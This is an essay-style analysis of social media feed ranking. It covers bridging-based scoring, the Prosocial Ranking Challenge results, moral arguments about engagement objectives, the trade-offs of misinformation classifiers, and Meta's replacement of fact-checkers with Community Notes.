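Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people approve of even though they usually disagree with each other. One way to score a post is to take the lower of the ratings it gets from two opposed groups, which Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did in one of the feeds they tested. The table applies this score to three invented notes correcting a politician's false claim about crime. Seventy left-leaning and thirty right-leaning people rate each note from 1 to 5 for helpfulness:

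| Note | Average rating, left (70 people) | Average rating, right (30 people) | Average of all 100 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the politician | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Quotes the official figures | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Blames left-wing newspapers | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 |

A simple average ranks the mocking note first because the left has more raters. Ranking by the lower of the two sides' ratings puts the official figures first, and would still do so if the right had 70 raters and the left 30.

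The best-known working example is X's Community Notes. Users rate one another's notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if it gets enough support from raters who tend to disagree. The software does not ask raters which party they support. It looks for the line that best divides them in their past ratings, and in simplified form it explains each rating as

**rating = h + v · s**

where v is the rater's position on that line, s is how far the note leans to one side, and h is the part of the note's appeal that does not depend on which side a rater is on. With the left at v = −1 and the right at v = 1, the mocking note has h = 3 and s = −2, while the note with the official figures has h = 3.5 and s = −0.5. The software selects notes with a high h.

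Agreement of this kind is evidence of accuracy because the two sides have different reasons to be wrong. Suppose that each group approves 80 per cent of true notes and 40 per cent of false ones, and that half of all notes are true. If one group approves a note, the probability that it is true rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If the other group also approves it, and its mistakes are independent of the first group's, the probability rises to 80 per cent. But if both groups share mistaken beliefs and so approve the same notes, the probability stays at 67 per cent. Where both main parties share a prejudice about a minority, a false note that confirms it could pass easily.

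True notes can also fail. If a type of correction embarrasses one side so much that it approves only 10 per cent of such notes, while the other side approves 80 per cent, then only 8 per cent would pass both groups (0.8 × 0.1), even if all of them are true. Requiring agreement therefore blocks many partisan falsehoods but also leaves some true and important corrections unseen. It treats the two sides as equally good judges even when one of them is right. Someone also has to decide which divide counts, because the divide over vaccines may not match the divide over taxes.

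The evidence from platforms is encouraging but limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Twitter staff which found that notes chosen this way scored better than others for helpfulness and for correcting false beliefs. They also cite a 2020 internal Facebook study, in which comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality, with more respectful language and less engagement with bullying. Neither finding includes an estimate of lost engagement.

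Agreement also takes time to establish, because someone has to write a note and enough people on both sides have to rate it while the post continues to spread. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a post's remaining views arrive every six hours. A note that appears after six hours would then accompany half of the post's total views, and one that appears after 18 hours would accompany an eighth. An engagement model can make its prediction as soon as the post goes up. To rank a feed by agreement as quickly, a platform would have to predict agreement too.

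### Five alternative feeds on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested that approach along with four others, in the largest independent comparison of ranking methods so far. They used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person got either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives, and the changes in the right-hand column are relative to the normal ranking:

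| Feed | What it did | Change in hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties | Not significant |
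| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political range | −0.044 SD |

For Diverse Approval, a language model estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both. Using a model avoids the wait for real ratings, but the researchers did not systematically check its estimates against what Democrats and Republicans actually think.

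With the five alternatives combined, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. All five estimates were in the same direction, but the combined result was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to examine. Participants' scores on questions about recent news, the outcome closest to accuracy, did not change significantly, and even inserting credible news did not improve them.

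People with the alternative feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook (0.37 minutes a day) and Reddit (0.2 minutes), and slightly more on X (0.32 minutes). Diverse Approval, by contrast, reduced time on X and made no significant difference on the other two. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for business and what is good for society. However, the extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, where both the benefits and the losses in engagement might be larger.

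The alternative feeds also made people's reported experiences slightly worse. Scores on survey questions about meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting or harmful posts fell by 0.038 SD overall. The fall was largest for Add News, at 0.068 SD, although that feed also had the largest estimated reduction in hostility. The researchers suggest that the news may have been unpleasant or may have displaced posts people cared about. A platform that adopted Add News would have to decide whether slightly less hostility between the parties is worth a slightly worse experience for users.

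## The argument that choosing a ranking objective is an ethical choice

A formula can trade one good against another without raising any moral question. A website that sorts recipes by cooking time favours speed over flavour, and that wrongs nobody. Choosing a ranking objective for a social media feed is an ethical choice only if the trade-offs matter to people's lives and someone is answerable for them. The case for thinking so has four premises and a conclusion:

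1. A platform with a feed must put posts in some order.
2. The orders it could use differ, in ways it can foresee, in how they affect people's important interests.
3. The platform controls which order it uses, and it knows the effects or could find them out.
4. Anyone who makes a choice like this owes moral reasons for it to the people it affects.
5. So a platform that chooses a ranking objective makes an ethical choice.

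An "ethical choice" here means one that people can reasonably call right or wrong, whether or not it was made well. Premise 1 is a factual claim that is true of anything that shows posts in a list. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical claims that evidence could refute. Premise 4 is a moral principle, which no experiment can test.

### Three different conclusions

The argument does not show that engagement is the wrong objective. A surgeon who picks between two operations makes an ethical choice even when the choice is the right one. To show that engagement is the wrong objective, critics must also argue that another workable objective would serve people better overall, even after counting what those people would lose in enjoyment and freedom to choose for themselves. Whether that is true could vary by platform.

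The argument also does not show that the law should intervene. Lawmakers might write a worse rule than the company's own, or have no right to impose one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), platforms told the US Supreme Court that state laws dictating how they moderate posts violated their freedom of expression. According to *First Amendment Governance*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, the Court decided the case on the requirements for challenging a whole law at once, but gave some guidance on what governments may do.

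Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, use additional premises to argue for regulation. They take from the philosopher Debra Satz four signs that a market is "noxious": it severely harms individuals, it harms society, it depends on people whose judgment is impaired, or it exploits people who have little choice but to take part. A market can be noxious if it shows just one of these signs strongly enough, and Castro and Pham think the trade of attention for free media shows all four strongly. They recommend following the example of tobacco regulation. The United States required warning labels on cigarettes from the mid-1960s, and the share of Americans who knew that smoking causes heart disease rose from 41 per cent in 1954 to 91 per cent in 2013.

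Their evidence of harm to individuals is mostly correlations between teenagers' mental health and time online, with a few trials, so it concerns social media in general, not ranking. Their remedy, warnings and ratings for screen time, would not change any ranking formula either. Even if they are right about regulation, that does not mean the law should set the ranking objective.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay identifies two principles behind the thinking of Facebook's engineers: the system should be neutral towards all content that does not break or nearly break the rules, and the algorithm knows best what people want. Together, these principles allow engineers to have no opinion about which posts should do well. If the argument for even the modest conclusion is sound, a company must be able to say why predicted engagement should decide the order. It may have a good answer, such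 as the consumer-choice defence, but that answer is a moral one.

### An unavoidable choice about things that matter

In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends the first premise by arguing that a platform cannot avoid interfering with its users. By contrast, theories of free speech usually concern when a state may interfere with people, and assume that it could leave them alone. Lazar imagines an authority that chooses the language a community will speak, watches how people use it and can easily change it. Telling this authority not to interfere would be useless, because any language it picked would make some things easier to say than others.

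Lazar sees one real merit in chronological feeds. By not judging which posts are better, a company avoids setting itself above its users. But such a feed leaves users with the tedious work of filtering, and the platform gives up its ability to direct public attention to things that deserve it. Premise 1 would not apply to a service that had no feed and offered only direct conversation.

Lazar lists the interests at stake as learning about the world, acting together, working out who one is, and entertainment. There is also a collective interest in a public that can hold powerful people to account. This makes accuracy matter beyond the individual reader, because a well-informed person still suffers if misled neighbours cannot join in a sensible decision. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, similarly warns that serving only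 individuals' well-being may harm society.

In *Stand out of our Light*, James Williams (2018), who worked at Google before studying the ethics of technology, starts from people's own goals, such as learning the piano or spending more time with family. Williams observes that nobody wakes up wondering how much time they can spend on social media that day, and compares engagement-driven products to a satnav that takes drivers to the wrong address. The comparison is too strong, because drivers tell a satnav where to go, whereas people often open a feed with no particular goal, and many keep returning to ranked feeds. But it does identify control over one's own time as an important interest that an engagement formula can ignore.

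Nguyen, in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, focuses more on how Twitter affects the people who post. They may come to inform, persuade or make friends, but Twitter scores their conversation like a game by counting likes, retweets and followers. Users can enjoy pursuing a simple goal if they give up their more complicated ones. The score is also a poor measure because a like usually records a first reaction, so an idea that readers come to appreciate a week later gets little credit. This only partly supports premise 2, since people can chase likes on a chronological feed too.

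Some philosophers ask whether businesses that compete for attention violate a right. Fortney's *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention* (2025) draws on Buddhist texts to argue that people have more than a right to direct their own attention. If such rights exist, a feed could violate them without causing harm that a survey would detect.

### Users and posters as the real cause

In *You and the Algorithm* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, argued that users do much to shape their own feeds. He compared a feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the groceries and the other decides what to cook and how much of each ingredient to use. Users do the shopping when they choose friends, Pages and groups, and the algorithm does the cooking. Clegg added that private messaging apps also carry bad and polarising content, although they have no ranking algorithm.

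The comparison makes users partly responsible for what they see, but the platform, as the cook, is responsible too. If the dinner is too salty, the cook can't just blame the partner who bought the salt. As the example of posts A and B showed, changing the weight on replies can put a different post on top even when the user's behaviour hasn't changed. Clegg accepts that Facebook's decision makers set the parameters, and that choices people make freely can add up to collective harm. The comparison also fits less well than it once did, because X's main feed now includes posts from accounts the user never chose to follow, which means the platform chooses some of the ingredients.

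People spread falsehoods on the messaging apps without any help from ranking, but ranking could still affect how far falsehoods spread on platforms that use it.

One party's responsibility also need not reduce another's. Someone who invents a lie about a vaccine, a neighbour who shares it and a company that shows it to a million strangers can each be answerable for their own part. Aylsworth and Castro (2022) argue in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* that individuals have duties to other people in this area, and those duties can exist alongside the platform's. Lazar points out that governments must still protect people's freedom when somebody else is threatening it. Platforms are not governments, but they make and enforce the rules under which their users communicate.

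How much blame users deserve depends partly on how freely they choose. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* attacks Clegg's picture of people as rational and well informed. Castro and Pham describe a method from a popular design guide: send a notification, prompt an easy action, give a reward of unpredictable size, and get the user to contribute something, such as a photo. They argue that products built this way bypass people's reason. Nguyen is more cautious, and says that Twitter only invites people to change their values and that they still have to accept. The numbered argument does not depend on who is right, because even if every reader chose freely, a false post about a vaccine could harm a baby who caught measles from one of them.

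### Small effects on very many people

Removing most posts from untrustworthy sources for three months had no measurable effect on what Facebook users believed. If ranking rules change people's beliefs so little, choosing one may seem too trivial to need a moral justification.

Suppose a platform has 200 million users, and its ranking formula makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to believe a false claim about a vaccine than another formula would. (All numbers here are invented.) The formula would then produce 200,000 extra believers, and if one in 10,000 of them died because they refused the vaccine, it would have caused 20 deaths. Yet an ordinary experiment would almost certainly miss the effect. If a fifth of users already believed the claim, researchers would need about 2.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

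Whether it is legitimate to add up such effects depends on what the 0.1 points consist of. If one user in a thousand changes their mind completely and the rest are unaffected, adding up the effects is only counting people, and each of the 20 deaths is as bad as any other death. Alternatively, everyone's confidence in the claim might rise slightly, say from 30 to 30.1 on a scale of 100. Multiplying that shift by the number of users also gives 200,000, but this figure may not count any actual believers, because nobody behaves differently.

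The second case can turn into the first. If people refuse the vaccine once their confidence passes 50, and users' confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100, a rise of 0.1 points would push 0.1 per cent of them past 50, which is again 200,000 people. A slight shift can therefore do serious harm when some people are already close to refusing.

It is less clear that harms add up to something serious when they are tiny for every user. A feed that wastes one second of each user's time can waste more than six years in total, but few people would think this as bad as taking six years from one person's life. Philosophers disagree about whether any number of trivial harms can outweigh a serious one. Anyone who adds up trivial harms must also add up trivial benefits, such as the second of amusement that many users got from the same feed.

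Lazar uses two cases to show how separate actions can combine. In both, a man is trapped in a tank, and each of a thousand people gets a reward for pressing a button. In the first case, each press has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding the tank, so if everyone presses, the chance that he drowns is about 63 per cent. In the second, each press adds a litre of water, and he drowns if the tank holds more than 700 litres. If everyone presses, he certainly drowns, but the man would still have drowned without any one person's litre. Lazar thinks many posts and likes work like this, so banning any one user would be out of proportion to what that person did.

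A platform is more like the person who built the tank and wired up all thousand buttons than like someone at a single button, because one decision about a ranking weight affects every user at once. It therefore can't plead, as each person at a button can, that it did very little.

A large audience makes it more urgent to learn whether the effect is harmful, but it does not make harm more likely than benefit. Suppose researchers' best estimate of the effect on false beliefs is 0.1 percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.7. Among 200 million users, that range runs from a million fewer believers to 1.4 million more. The actual direction of the effect on false beliefs is still uncertain. The evidence for Premise 2 is stronger for other interests, since experiments on X changed people's political opinions, and their feelings about their opponents, by changing what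 the feed showed.

### Limited control and good intentions

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. If one post is 10 per cent more engaging than another, ranking may compound the difference until the first has a hundred times the reach. Nobody could foresee that for a particular post. Premise 3 requires only that the company control which objective it uses and be able to learn something about the general results, as Facebook did when it found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation. The essay also attributes the engineers' lack of control partly to their own principles, because people who decline to form a view about what should do well have few ways to influence the results.

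Companies' tests are worst at detecting harm to society as a whole. Williams thinks waiting for rigorous trials would be a mistake, like demanding proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. That comparison assumes the technology is hostile, which is part of what the trials would test. Premise 3 requires only the weaker claim that a company that cannot be sure of the effects still decides how much risk to impose on other people and how hard to look for signs of harm.

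Williams writes that "no designer ever went into design to make people's lives worse" and that ultimately nobody is to blame. He quotes a scene from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* in which men sent to evict tenant farmers say that the bank is a monster which people made but cannot control. He also notices that the bank's men, not the farmers, talk about a monster. A story in which the system acts and no person decides is convenient for the people who run the system. Williams still calls the present situation intolerable and wants to change it, so even on his view the moral question remains when nobody is to blame.

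Castro and Pham quote Sean Parker, an early Facebook executive, who said that its creators knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology to capture people's time, "and we did it anyway". Parker was talking about attention, and his remark is not evidence that anyone wanted to misinform users.

Intentions affect how harshly to judge someone, since spreading a lie on purpose is worse than spreading it by accident. But someone who foresees harm as a side effect still needs a good reason to go ahead. A factory owner may not want the neighbours to fall ill, but once a doctor has shown that the smoke is making them ill, the lack of intent is no longer a sufficient defence. Facebook was in a similar position from 2019, when its own data scientists reported their findings on angry reactions.

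### Competition and shareholders

Competition limits a company's choice of ranking objective but does not remove it. A company might say that users would leave for a rival that still ranked by engagement, but some changes have little effect on use. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users' activity did not change. People are also slow to leave a network that their friends and audience use. Lazar gives the example of Twitter, which remained important to public debate after its sale despite changes that might have driven people away.

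If some users do leave, the result depends on where they go. Suppose that 2 in every 100 posts on a platform are false, and that a new objective would reduce this to 1, but some users would move to a rival where the figure is 4. If a fraction *f* of them move and everyone reads as many posts as before, the original users will see an average of (1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × 4, or 1 + 3*f*, false posts per 100. This is below 2 as long as fewer than a third of them leave. A company would therefore have a serious moral argument for keeping the old objective if it expected to lose half its users, but not if it expected to lose a twentieth.

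The objection is most convincing when several companies would accept a different objective but each would lose users by adopting it first. For example, two platforms might each lose 5 per cent of their users to the other by adding an accuracy term alone, but lose nobody if both added one. Both may then keep optimising for engagement even if their managers would prefer not to. This is a reason to blame those managers less, but it is also a reason for a common rule, so a company that cites competition in its defence strengthens the case for legal intervention.

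Market success does not show that a choice is morally acceptable. Castro and Pham point out that a market in votes might satisfy every buyer and seller and still damage the institutions that democracy needs.

Managers who say they owe it to shareholders to make as much money as they can are giving a moral reason, because they are appealing to a duty to keep faith with people who trusted the company with their savings. They have therefore accepted that their choice of ranking objective needs a moral justification. The duty also has limits, because shareholders cannot give managers a right they don't have themselves, such as a right to poison a river.

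In practice, managers seem to have considerable freedom. According to Clegg, Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking reduced the time people spent on the platform by 50 million hours a day and took billions of dollars off the company's market value. Mark Zuckerberg had said beforehand that people would spend less time on Facebook, but the company went ahead. It may have expected to benefit in the long run.

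Clegg also argues that extreme content is bad for business because advertisers do not want to appear beside it, as a boycott in 2020 showed. If so, the interests of shareholders and users coincide on hate speech. They are less likely to coincide on a plausible falsehood about a diet, because few advertisers would notice it.

### Consent and the duty to give reasons

Premise 4 covers only important interests, so it mostly avoids the objection that it would make almost every business decision an ethical choice. A baker who stops making a popular loaf disappoints customers, but no important interest is at stake and they can go elsewhere. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till affects its customers' health, so it probably does owe them a moral reason, though not a very elaborate one. A choice needs more justification when more is at stake and when people can't easily avoid its effects,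 and a large platform needs more than a shop on both counts.

Another objection is that users agreed to the service when they signed up. Lazar accepts that consent counts for something but argues that it cannot settle the matter. A person who dislikes a platform's rules can leave, but cannot move everyone else to a network with better ones. One person's consent also does not justify harm to somebody else. People who have never used Facebook still have to live with the result of an election in which its users voted.

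### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to rescue someone who has fallen in. They also think a person may refuse to rescue a stranger if doing so would require a large enough sacrifice, but may not push a stranger in to avoid the same sacrifice. It therefore matters whether a platform that promotes a false post is doing harm or only failing to stop a liar.

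Lazar distinguishes passive from active amplification. Putting up a noticeboard outside a village shop is passive amplification, because it gives an audience to everyone who pins up a notice. Delivering notices to particular people is active amplification. A platform that leaves a false post on its author's own page is doing something like passive amplification, while one that puts the post at the top of a stranger's feed is amplifying it actively.

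A company that leaves accuracy out of its ranking formula is still actively ranking posts, even if it describes the omission as a mere failure to act. Similarly, a driver who fails to brake is still driving the car that hits the pedestrian. This argument is harder to apply to a chronological feed, where the company still delivers the post, but only to people who follow an account that posted or reshared it, and does not pick it out from the others. In that respect the company is more like a postal service.

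A company that promotes a false post contributes to harm that the post's author and the person who believes it also help to bring about. This is worse than standing by but not as bad as lying, and the company deserves less blame if it had no way of knowing that the post was false. These distinctions help to determine how strong the platform's duty is, and so whether engagement is the wrong objective. They do not affect the more modest conclusion that choosing a ranking objective is an ethical choice, because even standing by can be wrong, especially when helping would take very little effort.

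The same distinction affects what posters can complain about. In Lazar's view, a state that silences people interferes with them, while a platform that limits their reach withholds help, and people generally have a stronger claim against interference than to help. Lazar still thinks a platform may not treat posters however it likes, since people who have built an audience in good faith have a legitimate interest in keeping it.

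### Negligence or specialisation

Nobody accuses a comedy channel of negligence for choosing sketches without checking whether they are true. A platform could likewise say that it specialises in entertainment and that its users can learn about the world elsewhere. This defence is reasonable if the audience knows what it is getting and little of the content affects serious decisions. For example, a feed of dances and pet videos could give accuracy zero weight without wronging anyone.

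The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that ranking by engagement makes sense only for entertainment. Science depends on accuracy and journalism on fairness, and a feed that distributes both according to clicks gives scientists and journalists a reason to care less about these standards. Platforms that start with entertainment tend to expand into other subjects. The essay reports that more than 60,000 TikTok accounts posted over 2.5 million videos about American politics in a 45-day period before the 2020 election. Lazar adds that entertainment and politics often overlap, so a platform cannot easily separate them.

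Political posts are still a small part of what most people see, about 6 per cent of the content on Facebook in the United States according to Clegg. That supports the entertainment defence for much of the feed, but it does not justify treating the whole feed alike, and some non-political posts concern health or money. Facebook has changed its weights for political posts alone, so a platform could consider accuracy when it ranks claims about vaccines and voting without doing so for jokes and wedding photographs. Unless a company tries to draw that boundary, however roughly, it is not specialising in any kind of content.

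Clegg writes that Facebook put official information about COVID-19 and the 2020 election at the top of people's feeds, and that its COVID-19 centre directed more than two billion people to credible sources. A company that does this accepts that people rely on it for more than amusement, and takes some care over accuracy even though its ranking formula has no term for accuracy.

Whether a zero weight is negligent therefore depends on what else the company does and how much effort it would take to do more. People are generally negligent when they could have foreseen a harm and prevented it with a burden much smaller than the harm. Leaving accuracy out is not careless for the many posts that nobody can assess well, but it is harder to excuse for a source with a long record of false stories, because the source is easy to identify and the risk is obvious. In 2020 Facebook could say that it demoted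 such sources based on fact-checks. Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, so it needs a better reason for leaving accuracy out there, unless it has an equally effective replacement.

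## Whether platforms may rank by accuracy and who should decide

If it would be wrong for a company to rank posts by accuracy, the company can hardly be negligent for not doing so. Some people who care a great deal about truth think it would be wrong, because they do not want a platform to act on its own view of what is true. They object that a private company would be the judge, that its judgments would favour one political side, that it would demote dissenters who later prove right, and that much of what people post is neither true nor false.

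### Objections to judging truth

A large platform's mistakes reach further than a newspaper's. If one newspaper wrongly dismisses a story, readers can find it in another, but a story that Facebook wrongly demotes loses reach among all its users at once, and few of them will know. Governments may also pressure a company that has built a tool for demoting falsehoods, since the same tool can demote anything an official calls false. According to *Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, governments have used "fake news" laws as a pretext for censoring journalists and political dissidents.

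The company can reply that it need not judge truth itself, because it can rely on outside fact-checkers, a source's record, or agreement between users who usually disagree. This helps, but the company still picks the fact-checkers, decides how far their verdicts lower a post, and can dismiss them. Acting on a verdict also puts the company's authority behind an answer, whereas a formula that ignores truth does not, even if it spreads a falsehood. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the judgment outside the company and to act only in clear cases. It is a weaker reason to give accuracy no weight, because the formula will put either the true post or the false one first anyway.

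Bias is harder to prove than people on either side tend to assume. Suppose supporters of one party post 300 false claims in a week and supporters of another post 100. A checker who catches 80 per cent of each will demote 240 posts from the first party and 80 from the second. The checker has treated both parties alike, but looks biased if we only count demotions. A better test compares how often the checker marks true posts from each side as false, and how often the checker misses false ones. A politically mixed panel could judge a sample of the verdicts.

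That test covers only the posts that someone chose to check. A checker who gets every verdict right can still be unfair by examining only one party's claims. The panel will also tend to split over the claims that divide the parties, where people most suspect bias.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion because they think it false assume that they cannot be wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began to remove posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when scientists and governments were again investigating where the virus came from. The evidence had never justified treating the question as settled, although the claim had not been shown to be true. Such mistakes can also be hard to correct, because people who never hear a dissenting claim will not look for evidence that would support it.

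Demotion is milder than removal, and engagement ranking also gives dissenters little protection, because it favours posts that provoke a reaction, so a correct but dull objection ranks low. A platform could demote only claims that strong direct evidence contradicts, and review its list at fixed dates. But suppose that 1,000 posts contradict expert opinion and 20 of them later prove right. If one of the 20 is an early warning about a dangerous drug, hiding it could do more harm than the 980 false posts combined. Stricter limits on demotion would reduce the number of such mistakes, but the remaining ones would involve the claims that experts were most confident were false.

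A penalty for probable falsehood does not affect jokes, prayers and family news, and Meta's fact-checking programme exempted posts without a verifiable claim. Other posts are harder to classify. A prayer is neither true nor false, but a promise that prayer will cure a child's leukaemia without treatment is a dangerous factual claim. The question "Why are so many young athletes collapsing?" is not an assertion, but it can leave readers believing something false. If a platform exempts opinions and questions, people who want to spread falsehoods will learn to phrase them that way. Meta also exempted politicians' speech, including some of the claims most likely to affect an election.

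### When most flagged posts are not false

Fact-checkers can examine very few posts, so ranking by accuracy on a large scale would need software. Even good software makes many mistakes when falsehoods are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of posts are false, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 posts, the result is:

| | False | Not false | Total |
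|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

The classifier is right about 95 per cent of all posts, but about 85 per cent of the posts it flags are not false. If π is the share of posts that are false, s the share of false posts it catches and f the share of other posts it wrongly flags, then

**share of flagged posts that are false = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))**

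A platform can lower the share of wrong flags by running the classifier where falsehoods are more common. If 20 per cent of the posts it checked were false, as might happen with posts repeating a known rumour, only 18 per cent of its flags would be wrong. The platform could also have people review the flagged posts. If the reviewers made errors at the same rates as the software, but independently of it, they would confirm 810 of the 900 false posts and about 248 of the 4,950 others. The share of wrong flags would then fall from 85 to 23 per cent. In practice, the reviewers' errors would probably overlap with the software's, because some posts are hard for anyone to judge.

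Engineers can also make a classifier more cautious, so that it wrongly flags fewer posts but misses more false ones. How cautious it should be depends on which error is worse. Let k be the number of times worse it is to miss a false post than to demote one that is not false. The table shows the total harm from 100,000 posts at three invented settings, counting each wrong demotion as 1 and each missed falsehood as k:

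| Setting | False posts missed | Other posts demoted | Harm if k = 1 | Harm if k = 5 | Harm if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demotion | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Cautious | 700 | 50 | 750 | 3,550 | 14,050 |
| Middle | 400 | 495 | 895 | 2,495 | 8,495 |
| Aggressive | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 5,450 | 6,950 |

The cautious setting does least harm if the two errors are equally bad, the middle one if a missed falsehood is five times as bad, and the aggressive one if it is twenty times as bad. For a single post with probability p of being false, demotion does less harm than leaving the post alone when

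**p > 1 / (1 + k)**

The cut-off is 0.5 when k is 1, about 0.17 when k is 5 and about 0.05 when k is 20. Choosing k is the problem of inductive risk again, and better software would not remove it. A platform could reasonably use a high k for fake cancer cures and a low one for disputes about a politician's record.

People who want no demotion at all can also use this table to defend their view. If a wrong demotion is ten times as bad as a missed falsehood, k is 0.1, and doing nothing causes a harm of 100, compared with 120 for the cautious setting. But they have to believe that a wrong demotion is more than about six times as bad as a missed falsehood. That is easier to believe when the wrongly demoted post is a dissident's report of a massacre than when it is an advertisement for vitamins.

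A smaller penalty reduces the harm of each wrong flag but also does less to stop real falsehoods. Companies may find it hard to choose a penalty that is actually small, as the earlier simulation of a spreading post showed.

### Why Meta ended fact-checking in the United States

Until 2025, Meta paid outside organisations to fact-check posts on Facebook and Instagram in the United States. PolitiFact's *Meta ending third party fact checking partnership* explains that fact-checkers reviewed material that Meta's systems flagged, chose claims by their own editorial standards, and investigated them using documents, data and interviews. If they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people.

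On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and introduce user-written notes modelled on X's Community Notes. Hammer (2025) reports in *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram* that Mark Zuckerberg said fact-checking had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". He also accused the fact-checkers of political bias and said they had destroyed more trust than they created. According to City AM's *Zuckerberg's Meta drops fact checking filters in return to 'free speech'*, he accepted that more harmful content might spread, and many people saw the change as an attempt to align the company with Donald Trump, who was about to return to office.

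Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and co-founded the International Fact-Checking Network, answered the charge of bias in OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). He said that the organisations in the programme had signed a code requiring them to be transparent and nonpartisan, and that Meta had valued their independence until the morning it announced the programme's end. The organisations may not always have followed the code, but Zuckerberg's complaint about mistakes does not establish how often they were wrong.

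Part of Zuckerberg's case was a value judgment. He gave more weight to wrong demotions than Meta had before, which amounts to choosing a lower k, and a reasonable person could agree with him. But that judgment did not require Meta to end the programme. The fact-checkers rated posts, and Meta decided how a rating affected a post's reach. If the penalties were too harsh, Meta could have reduced them and kept the ratings.

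When Facebook replaced fact-checkers with notes in the United States, it also changed how it orders feeds. A note adds text beneath a post but, according to the Oversight Board, does not lower the post's distribution as a "false" rating could.

Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* reports that Meta did not consult the Oversight Board before making these changes. Meta later asked the Board which countries it should leave out when it introduces Community Notes abroad. The Board's answer therefore does not cover whether Meta was right to end fact-checking in the United States, or whether notes work better than fact-checkers.

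The Board found that notes could improve debate and restrict speech less than other measures, but it had "serious doubts" about how well they could deal with misinformation linked to harm. Most of its evidence came from X. In one study it cites, 8.3 per cent of proposed notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another found an average delay of 65.7 hours. Meta reported in September 2025 that about 6 per cent of the notes in its own programme were published. During the riots that followed the 2024 Southport killings in England, five prominent accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times on X, and only one of those posts received a note.

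Coordinated groups may also be able to suppress notes. The Board cites research on X in which hostile raters could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing, even when they made up only 5 to 20 per cent of all raters. It advised Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and out of repressive countries until Meta could show that it protects contributors' privacy.

None of this shows that fact-checkers were faster or covered more. The Board had found earlier that they never reviewed the overwhelming majority of the posts in their queues. But note writers often cite fact-checkers as sources, so the notes may get worse too if Meta stops paying fact-checkers. Meta had renewed its contracts with fact-checkers in other countries for 2026, for less money, according to media reports that the Board cites.

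### Leaving the decision to the company

A platform knows more about its ranking system than anyone else. It has the data, can test a new weight on millions of people, and can reverse a mistake within hours. That makes it competent to predict what users will do, but gives it no special skill in judging whether a claim about a vaccine is true. Its tests also miss most harm to people who do not use the service.

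A platform's right to decide is similar to a newspaper's. Nobody elects an editor, and readers who dislike the front page can buy another paper. The comparison weakens when people cannot leave without losing touch with their friends, and when one company's rules affect how a whole country argues about politics. Meta's Oversight Board is an attempt to make the company's decisions more legitimate. *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, published by Just Security, discusses whether the Board's opinion is another check on platform power. It is a limited check, because Meta chose the question and could decline the advice. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta said it would implement the first recommendation "in part". The Board's consultation drew 23 public comments on a policy that could affect billions of people. Still, outsiders had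 more say than they did in January 2025.

### Letting users choose

Users have the best claim to decide what goes into their own feeds. They know whether they opened the app for jokes or for news, although they cannot tell from a post alone whether its claims are true. They could leave that judgment to someone they trust, as people do when they choose a newspaper. Bluesky accepts feeds built by outsiders. If larger platforms did the same, universities, churches and news organisations could offer their own rankings, and no single company's errors would reach everyone. The people who run these feeds might still compete for engagement, especially if they depended on advertising.

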